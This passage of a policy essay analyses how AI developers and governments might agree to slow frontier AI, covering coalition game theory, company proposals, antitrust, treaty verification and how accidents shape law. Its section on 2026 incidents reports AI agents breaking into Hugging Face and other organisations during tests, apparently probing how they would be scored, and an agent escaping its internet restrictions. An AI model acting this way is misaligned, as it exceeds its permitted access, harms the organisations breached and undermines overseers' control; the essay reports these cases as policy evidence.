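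In 1994 another economist, Scott Barrett, asked which international agreements would last if nobody could enforce them. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the example, only a coalition of four is self-enforcing. If one of the four left, the other three would give up because they would be making a loss, and the one that left would get nothing instead of 2. If all six joined, one could leave and get 15 instead of 8, because the other five would continue.

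Barrett's discouraging result was that self-enforcing agreements tend to have few members or to achieve little. Changing the value of each developer's restraint shows why:

| Value of one developer's restraint to each of the six | Members of a self-enforcing agreement | Total gain from that agreement | Total gain if all six held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 52 | 156 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 48 |
| 1.8 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

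When restraint is very valuable, two developers can profit by holding back on their own, and the other four have no reason to join. All six join only when one developer's restraint is worth less than 2 units to each of them, and each then gains less than 2 units from the agreement.

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 looks like a broad and shallow agreement. It includes most of the leading American developers, but it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee rather than the pace of development.

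Barrett's result only partly fits the frontier, because four developers that stop may gain very little if a fifth with similar abilities carries on. Suppose holding back is worth 18 units to each developer if all six do it, and nothing otherwise. Then k is 6, and no developer can benefit while staying out. This makes the agreement easier to keep, unless a developer that went ahead alone could take its rivals' customers. If those customers were worth 15 units, it would leave, because staying gives it only 8.

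One remedy is to put countries that stay out at an economic disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders, as long as the members controlled the chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

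### "I will if you will"

In the original example, a developer that held back first would lose 7 units until others followed. If the agreement took effect only once four developers had signed, signing early would not risk that loss. Treaties often work this way. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could take effect only after 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

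If an agreement among six developers takes effect once four have signed, each may wait in the hope that four others will sign. Requiring all six to sign removes any gain from waiting, but it gives the most reluctant developer a veto. If each were 90 per cent likely to sign and they decided independently, at least four would sign 98 per cent of the time, but all six would sign only 53 per cent of the time. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests still hasn't taken effect because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and several haven't.

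Conditional promises can have the same effect without a treaty. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if every rival did so had the highest possible threshold. A promise to slow down if OpenAI and Google did would be easier to test.

People also show what they want by saying when they would support a pause. Amodei opposes one partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If so, his objection is about who would take part. If not, getting more parties to agree wouldn't change his mind, and he should argue that his other objections are enough to reject a pause.

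Promises of this kind work only if each side can see what the others are doing. Otherwise two companies could each wait for the other to start, or each suspect the other of cheating.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps that require progressively more actors.

- One company can let in embedded evaluators. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise about pace, and he compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).
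- Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks some of this would need government support.
- The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Companies needn't take the steps in order. Since laws take time, Amodei also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He hopes slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models become critically dangerous. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

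His November essay asked for a law based on five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarised:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop an even more advanced one.
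5. Companies must meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei said Anthropic's own 14-day wait could also grow over time.

This goes further than Amodei's June proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which did not include a speed limit. He compared AI models to aircraft and asked for a government power to block their deployment if tests found unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research.

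A law wouldn't need the consent of Meta or xAI, but it would need that of the House, probably 60 senators and the President. It could apply to very few companies. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The financial conditions partly address the complaint that Anthropic's rules would burden much smaller companies.

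### OpenAI's capability thresholds

Altman and Brockman published their plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because they think people could lose control of a system that far exceeded their understanding, even if it shared their goals. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved.

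The plan builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He asked developers to agree on measures of AI progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

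OpenAI's proposed measure is perplexity, combined with other evaluations. A language model reads text in small pieces and predicts each piece from those before it. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece that actually comes next, its perplexity over N pieces is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

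Developers can calculate perplexity for any language model, but the scores may not be comparable. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of one in 10 billion. If one model divides the sentence into ten pieces, its perplexity is 10. If the other divides it into 20, its perplexity is about 3.2, although it predicted the sentence no better. Developers could avoid this problem by averaging over characters instead of pieces and using the same text for every model, provided no model had seen that text in training.

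Pachocki himself said that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable. OpenAI has promised to publish its scores, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

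Under both companies' plans, a company would have to show better safeguards before it advances, and Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. But Amodei wants a law to define what is safe enough, while OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies and doesn't say who would verify it. In Barrett's terms, OpenAI's agreement would have to be self-enforcing.

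### Who is outside the circle?

An agreement without Google would now be unlikely to slow the frontier for long. Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, before these releases, the writer Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch them. If he were right, k for American companies would be two.

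Alberto reported that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk did too, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did only this could keep using its best models to build better ones, so Musk's alternative would not address what worries Amodei most. Meta has signed the White House accord, but Zuckerberg had complained in July about rivals' talk of "doom". No Chinese developer belongs to the circle.

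The companies have at least discussed possible terms. In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had considered, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Would an agreement break antitrust law?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal between competitors to produce less as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. An agreement to train fewer models or release them later could look a lot like such a deal.

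Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and said such arguments belonged in Congress. AI companies that justified a joint slowdown by the dangers of racing would be making a similar argument.

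Agreements on how to test models or report accidents carry much less antitrust risk than agreements to slow down, because courts normally weigh the benefits of technical standards against any harm to competition. Each company can also decide on its own to slow down. But a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is risky, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted them.

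Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, ABC News reported. He is right about most testing and security work. Amodei's warning that some coordination is "legally challenging" applies better to limits on the pace of development.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement on the pace of AI development, but a small one if Congress and the President want companies to slow down. Companies can legally lobby together for a law limiting that pace, and obeying such a law isn't conspiring with rivals. The Defense Production Act also lets the President approve some voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims.

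### Washington and Beijing

In mid-September, neither government seemed interested in slowing down. Trump had rejected the idea, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global governance, according to Alberto.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

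Progress towards restraint has been modest. At the end of November, Amodei praised the White House for the incident hotline and for encouraging further cooperation, but mentioned no agreed limit on development. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the midterm elections, Wiblin described a treaty with China as something the United States might want to pursue one day.

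Wiblin thinks stronger export controls would improve America's position in such talks, because America could offer to relax them. Amodei also wants to combine talks with export controls. But the Global Times' reaction shows a difficulty, because a country that already sees safety proposals as a plan to hold it back may take tighter controls as proof.

Amodei described three possible agreements with rival states, according to ABC News. He thinks the easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

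### Treaty proposals and what inspectors would have to see

Researchers outside government have published more ambitious drafts. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, with a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. In 2025 Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a network of national safety institutes could audit models above a computing threshold and pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

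The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025 is stricter. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitored smaller ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

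These agreements require different kinds of inspection:

| Agreement | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous uses | Whether models refuse to help with them, and whether governments are using AI for them in secret |
| Tests before release | How the model behaves, and whether the company releases the version it submitted |
| Limit on self-improvement | What a company's newest models are doing inside the company |
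| Cap on training | Where the advanced chips are and how much training they do |
| One international laboratory | That nobody else is using enough chips to build advanced AI |

Amodei's order, from easiest to hardest, reflects how much governments would have to give up under each agreement, not how easy it would be to check. A state could use a modest model to help design a weapon, and inspectors would have little chance of finding out. Governments would have to give up far more under a cap on training, but it would be easier to check because the chips are physical and come from very few factories.

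The speed of modern chips explains why the institute's draft sets its chip limit so low. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, or perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in a real training run. At that training rate, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and a cluster of 100,000 would take about seven hours. An annual visit to a large data centre would therefore be useless, and inspectors would need continuous monitoring or reliable records of what the chips had done.

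Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to get such records in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would collect records from a random sample of chips and check whether they matched the training that the developer had declared. If a secret run used 1 per cent of the chips, inspecting 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors could therefore catch a large hidden run without examining every chip, and perhaps without learning many of the developer's secrets. But the method doesn't work if someone can falsify the records, or if the run uses chips that inspectors don't know about.

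A limit on self-improvement is harder to verify. A company may use the same model to write code for a customer and for its own next model, so evaluators would learn little from counting its chips. They would have to see what its employees and AI agents were working on. Companies might allow an American evaluator that access, but neither government is likely to allow it to the other's inspectors.

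### How much time would an agreement buy?

Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. This is consistent with Epoch AI's average of seven months. The size of the lead limits what American restraint can achieve alone.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and drops to half its normal speed, while China continues at full speed. China would catch up after 14 months. By then the frontier would have made only seven months' normal progress, a delay of seven months. A complete halt would produce the same delay, but China would catch up sooner. However much the United States slows down, it can't delay the frontier by more than its lead if China keeps its own pace.

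If the normal lead is L months, and American and Chinese developers move at fractions a and c of their normal speed, the delay when China catches up is

L × (1 − a)/(c − a),

provided China is moving faster. If export controls reduced China to 70 per cent of its normal speed and the Americans halved theirs, the delay would be 17.5 months. Amodei's "extra year or two" would then be possible without an agreement with China, but only if the controls worked that well.

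Thezvi thinks America's real lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier very far after catching up. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had no newer American models to copy. But Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models, which would make the lead smaller. If so, China could start from wherever the Americans stopped, and the Americans would gain almost no time by slowing down. Better security is therefore worth having before a slowdown as well as during one.

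One argument is that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough, because their developers lead the field. It would cover every company now near the frontier and the Chinese developers that publish many of the best open models. By controlling chokepoints in the chip supply chain, the two governments and a few chipmaking allies could keep other countries from buying enough processors to take the lead.

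The opposing case is that followers need fewer processors every year to reach a given capability. Suppose a company in a third country has a hundredth of the leaders' training budget. If the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year, the company could match a frozen frontier after two years. If the cost falls 40-fold a year, as OpenAI estimates, it would need 15 months. Open models that people have already downloaded would give it a head start.

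| Who holds back | Who catches up | Longest likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Another American company | About seven weeks |
| All American developers | China | About seven months, or longer if export controls slow China down |
| All American and Chinese developers | A company elsewhere with a hundredth of the budget | 15 months to two years |

The last estimate may be too pessimistic, because the leading companies do much of the research that makes training cheaper. If they stopped, costs would probably fall more slowly, especially under an agreement that restricted such research. A follower that reached the old frontier would also need much more money to go beyond it.

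The longer the delay, the more countries must agree to it. Two governments could probably slow the frontier for a year. To hold it back for a decade, they would also need to get the consent of every other country that could build a large data centre, or stop it from getting chips.

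## Can accidents and shocks carry restraint past veto points?

The US and Chinese governments have shown little interest in slowing AI development, but a serious accident might change that. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm or near-harm that draws attention to a problem. Some focusing events have led Congress to pass a law it had blocked for years, while others drew attention but didn't change the law.

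### Long pauses and sudden jumps

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that policy hardly changes most of the time and occasionally changes a great deal, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), they trace it to limited attention. Governments receive far more information than they can process, because agencies, lobbyists and researchers all have reasons to supply it. Politicians therefore watch a few signs of trouble and neglect the rest until one becomes impossible to ignore. American policymakers, for example, had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse became public. A policymaker with unlimited attention would weigh every sign by its relevance and reliability, and adjust policy a little whenever the total changed.

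Budgets offer a way to test this. Suppose this year's budget Pₜ is last year's plus a random adjustment eₜ:

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

If each change is the sum of many separate influences, the changes should follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If attention is limited, tiny and huge changes should both be more common than in a normal distribution.

Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, examined almost 4,000 annual changes in about 60 categories of US federal spending between 1947 and 2008. Most were between a 5 per cent cut and a 15 per cent rise. But some rises were so large that he grouped the most extreme at 150 per cent to keep the graph readable.

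A bell curve can't produce both results. In Jones and Baumgartner's similar data, which end in 2003, the typical programme grew by about 4 per cent a year, and the standard deviation of the changes was about 35 percentage points. If changes followed a bell curve with that average and spread, only 22 per cent would lie between −5 and +15 per cent, and about one in 65,000 would be a rise of 150 per cent or more.

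Epp and Baumgartner, in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, checked whether quirks in the data had created the pattern of long pauses and sudden jumps, and found that removing those quirks made little difference. Other researchers have found the pattern in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts. Britain has far fewer veto points than the United States, so veto points can't be the only cause of the pattern.

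Veto points probably make the pattern more extreme. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009) and found that friction (resistance to change) increases at later stages of policymaking in all three. After an AI accident, hearings and speeches should therefore be easier to get than a law.

Suppose growing danger from AI would justify making the law one unit stricter every year, but supporters of restraint can overcome resistance only once the law is five units weaker than the danger justifies. The law stays the same for four years and then jumps by five units. If they need a gap of ten, it stays the same for nine years and then jumps by ten. In this example, resistance delays restraint and makes it more abrupt, but doesn't prevent it.

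The budget evidence doesn't show when the next jump will come or in which direction. Baumgartner thinks a large change is unlikely unless the existing policy has been discredited and a widely accepted alternative is available. An accident may do a lot to discredit permissive AI rules, but it doesn't supply an alternative.

### The draft in the drawer

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, studied why attention to a problem so often produces no change. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises his 1984 account, in which a major change needs three "streams" to come together. People must be paying attention to a problem, a workable solution must exist, and politicians must have the motive and opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called such a moment a window of opportunity, and most of these windows close before anyone uses them.

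Because attention can shift within days but a workable law may take years to write, somebody usually has to write the law before the accident. Kingdon described how specialists, officials and interest groups revise a proposal until it seems practical, affordable and acceptable to elected politicians, a process he called softening. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time and resources in a favourite proposal, then wait for a problem they can attach it to. Politicians may also pay lasting attention to a problem only when they know a solution exists.

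As a made-up example, if public attention, an acceptable draft and a willing government each occurred independently in one year out of five, all three would coincide about once in 125 years. If an acceptable draft were always ready, they would coincide about once in 25 years.

Kingdon also thought that institutions could obstruct change by opposing one another, but that several institutions challenging one another's positions could also create pressure for it. The dispute between Washington and the states over AI has done some of both, since the states' laws are one reason technology companies want a federal law.

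This framework's weakness is its flexibility. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, but they report complaints that researchers use the same words with different meanings. When a law fails, anyone can say afterwards that the policy window wasn't open. It is more useful to ask what drafts are available and what they would do, because people can answer that before the next accident.

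### Why only some disasters change the law

*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful, and says they work differently across policy areas. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes with hurricanes. Earthquake scientists and engineers used each new earthquake to argue for better prevention. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so Congress talked mainly about relief for the victims.

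The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been trying to agree on an oil-spill law for about 14 years, and one of the main disputes was whether it should override stricter state rules on liability. After the accident, both chambers passed a bill with no votes against the final text, and the President signed it in August 1990, 17 months after the spill. The law let the states keep their rules and required new tankers to have double hulls. The case had everything Kingdon thought necessary, including drafts that legislators had argued over for years.

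The massacre at an elementary school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012 did not lead Congress to expand background checks on gun buyers. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported checks for more gun sales, the President wanted a law, and two senators had a compromise ready. In April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour, but the bill needed 60 votes. The killings had not persuaded enough of the senators who could block it.

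Veto player theory helps explain the difference. In the earlier example, the four veto players are at 1.5, 4, 6 and 9 and the law is at 2, so the player at 1.5 blocks any tightening. If an accident moves that player's ideal point to 3, it will accept anything up to 4, and so will the others. An accident that made only the players at 6 and 9 more worried would not change the law, however many voters agreed with them.

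Suppose the four players pass a law at 4. A year later, the reluctant player has forgotten the accident and wants 1.5 again. It can't loosen the law, because the player who wants the law kept at 4 will veto any change. Veto points therefore make it harder for a shock to produce a law, but they also help the law survive after people lose interest, even if it is a bad law passed in a panic.

Repeated disasters may achieve more than a single one. The Scholars Strategy Network page *Thomas A. Birkland* describes his later model, in which governments learn by accumulating experience from earlier disasters. The American record on gun laws loosely fits this model. After another school massacre, at Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, 15 Republican senators joined the Democrats to pass a narrower gun law within about a month.

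But a disaster can also distract a government from other kinds of danger. Birkland and a co-author studied the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and found that federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, contributed to some of the failures. The change in priorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001 mattered more, because the government had concentrated on terrorism and paid less attention to natural hazards. The example suggests that dispersed authority doesn't explain everything that goes wrong when many bodies share responsibility.

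### What lasted after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was a shock without an accident, because it showed millions of people what AI could do before it had done much visible harm. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company announced such a pause. The main responses instead came from governments:

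- In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.
- In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below thresholds of their own. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.
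- Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test models. Both still exist, under names that no longer include the word "safety".
- The European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act, and these are still in force.

Biden could issue his order, and Trump could revoke it, without anyone else's consent. The Parliament and the member governments had to agree to the European duties, and would have to agree again to remove them. The institutes are a partial exception, since they depended mostly on executive decisions but survived changes of government, with new names and priorities. None of these measures was mainly meant to slow frontier development.

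Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, concluded that the window had been too small for what safety advocates attempted. He thought they had asked for strict rules that would have imposed immediate costs to prevent dangers that had not yet appeared. When early warnings, especially about AI and biological weapons, seemed exaggerated, the advocates lost credibility they would need later. They had also given their opponents a reason to organise. Leicht considered the safety institutes the main success, because they built expertise while provoking little opposition.

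His criticism of the timing is partly fair, but he was too pessimistic about the failed California bill, SB 1047. Within about a year of his article, California and New York had both enacted weaker laws on frontier AI. This is much like the softening that Kingdon described. Removing the bans on dangerous releases made the proposals acceptable, but it meant that the drafts ready when the next shock came were mostly about disclosure.

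Leicht also thought that advocates might do better to wait for medium-sized harms, which would attract attention without their help. He conceded that this argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, with no large warning beforehand.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

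These incidents were closer to a focusing event than ChatGPT's release had been, because AI systems had done damage that their makers didn't intend. But nobody died, and most voters had probably never used Hugging Face. The table lists the main responses and, for comparison, an unrelated scandal over chips. Each event in the second column came before the response but did not necessarily cause it.

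| Date in 2026 | What came first | Response | Binding or voluntary? | Slowing or overseeing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Voluntary | Slowing, briefly |
| August | Anthropic's disclosures | Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests and some riskier training for several weeks | Voluntary | Slowing, in part |
| Early September | The attack on Hugging Face | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI | Binding only if the Senate compels answers | Overseeing |
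| Mid-September | An Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Overseeing |
| Late September | An OpenAI agent's escape from its internet restrictions | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for 11 days | Voluntary | Slowing, briefly |
| 29 September | The summer's incidents and calls to slow down | Six companies signed the White House accord | Voluntary | Overseeing |
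| 16 and 23 November | A scandal over Megaspeed, a customer of Nvidia | New limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, and sanctions on Megaspeed | Binding | Neither, because they limit Chinese access |
| November | The midterm elections | Democrats promised investigations, and House members formed an AI safety caucus | The caucus has no power to bind companies | Overseeing |
| 19 November | The incidents and the elections | Representative Trahan outlined a stricter FRONTIER Act | Binding if it becomes law | Overseeing |

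The binding measures in force did not slow American developers, who were slowed only by measures they adopted themselves. The table omits the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies, which an official confirmed on 30 September, because, according to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It also omits Anthropic's delay of its next model, because the company said no incident had prompted the delay.

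### The White House accord

The commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence resemble parts of the federal bills already under discussion. President Trump signed it alongside the companies' leaders and called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

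The accord avoided the veto points in Congress by not going through it. This made it quick, but it also means that a company can stop complying without breaking a law, and the next President can ignore it. It could still do some good if an auditor finds a serious problem and the company fixes it. But a voluntary agreement can make a law less likely, because politicians who have already responded to an incident are under less pressure to do more.

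Kingdon's conditions help explain why the response was weak. The incidents drew attention, but the federal proposals with the broadest support dealt with disclosure and audits. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, grew out of a draft its sponsors had published five weeks before the attack. The bill from Representative Casar and Senator Sanders would have gone much further, but it had not been through the softening that makes a proposal acceptable to other politicians. Amodei published his detailed principles for a speed limit only at the end of November.

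ABC News reported in September that competition, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition also stood in the way of a coordinated slowdown, even though several industry leaders had just called for one. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, hoped the moment would lead the industry to judge its success as airlines do, by punctuality and years without a crash. He said people accept serious AI failures but not crashes of commercial aircraft.

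The chip scandal drew a faster response. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to the head of Nvidia. Within four weeks, as Lau and colleagues describe, the Commerce Department issued its new rule on overseas data centres and restricted Megaspeed's access to American technology. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip controls to the annual defence bill.

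Officials may have been working on the new rule already, so the scandal was probably not its only cause. But the scandal met Kingdon's conditions much better than the attack on Hugging Face did. The bills already existed, both parties were suspicious of China, and the bills could be attached to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. A shock could therefore help American AI policy get past veto points, at least when the policy limited a rival.

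It is too early to conclude that the incidents of 2026 have failed to produce restraint. By early December, less than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. At the same point after the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress was still a year away from passing its law.

### What voters were worried about

According to Lau and colleagues, an NBC exit poll in November found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Politicians who want to be re-elected should notice a majority that large. But the result combines two issues, so a voter angry about electricity bills and one afraid of losing control of AI could give the same answer. Only the second would have much reason to demand slower development.

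Democrats will have a new majority in Congress, but the oversight they have promised covers many subjects besides AI companies, including government surveillance, Elon Musk's satellite business and the Federal Communications Commission. The first hearings planned for December were about Nvidia. Even a party that wants to act has limited attention, and the Nvidia scandal could draw it away from the summer's incidents, much as terrorism drew attention away from natural hazards after 2001.

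Some groups are preparing for the next shock. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members, plans to respond rapidly to AI failures. It would use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to find out what happened, and then advise Congress. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a plan for compulsory incident reporting, liability rules and a government power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would restrain releases more than training, but politicians could adopt the proposal after an accident.

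### Shocks that speed up a race

A shock can also push policy away from restraint. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Americans feared falling behind. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a law to pay for more education in science and languages. The veto points that often delay legislation did not stop this very large response, because nearly everyone who could have blocked it wanted the country to go faster.

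ChatGPT's release had a similar effect on companies. Google's managers treated it as an emergency, and in 2023 the company rushed out its own chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories. Governments discussed the dangers of frontier AI that year while the competition to build it intensified.

Whether a shock leads to restraint or faster development depends largely on whom people blame. If an American company loses control of its own agents, the obvious response is to restrain the company. If China uses AI in a successful cyberattack, many politicians will probably want American companies to build better models sooner. An accident whose cause remains unclear could strengthen both demands, because each side would cite it as evidence.

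### When the first severe accident comes too early

Waiting for accidents to produce restraint is safe only if the early ones are survivable. Suppose again that one accident in ten is beyond recovery. If the first accident is always enough to bring about an effective law, the chance that it comes too late is 10 per cent. If governments need the experience of three accidents, the chance that at least one of them is beyond recovery is

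1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, or 27 per cent.

Even a survivable accident may leave little time to legislate. Congress took 17 months to pass a law in response to the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The best AI model has recently changed about every seven weeks, and at that rate it would change about ten times in 17 months. A law that took that long might be designed for models that frontier developers no longer used.

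A government can act much faster when it already has the power to. The United States forced Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. Legislators could apply the same approach to development by passing a law now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, the law might require companies to stop training more capable models until an agency had investigated. In a similar spirit, "Pacing the Frontier" called for the tools to slow AI to be in place before anyone needed them.

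Such a law would still have to get past today's veto points, but it might be easier to pass than an immediate limit. A legislator who thinks the danger is imaginary should expect the law never to take effect, and so to do little harm. Legislators would have to agree on what kind of event was serious enough and who would decide that it had happened. A company that had just lost control of its model would have a strong incentive to dispute both.

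## Does concentrated authority restrain more? Nuclear power, modified crops and AI in China

A government that could halt AI development by order would not need to prepare a law in advance and hope that an accident made the law acceptable, but it would still have to want a halt. Dispersed authority can explain weak restraint only if concentrated authority restrains more, and the history of nuclear power suggests it may not.

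### Nuclear power in the United States and France

The United States and France had very similar nuclear policies at the time of the 1973 oil crisis, according to the sociologist Jasper (1990), in *Nuclear Politics*. Within a few years they had gone in opposite directions. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) gives these figures for American electricity companies:

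| Years | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–74 | 107 | 14 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 |

The 100 cancelled reactors made up 45 per cent of all nuclear capacity American companies had ordered. France connected 52 reactors to its grid between 1975 and 1990. In 2021, nuclear power supplied 68 per cent of electricity in France and 19 per cent in the United States, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear power plants generated 68% of France’s electricity in 2021* (2023). The United States still has the world's largest fleet because most of the reactors its companies finished kept running.

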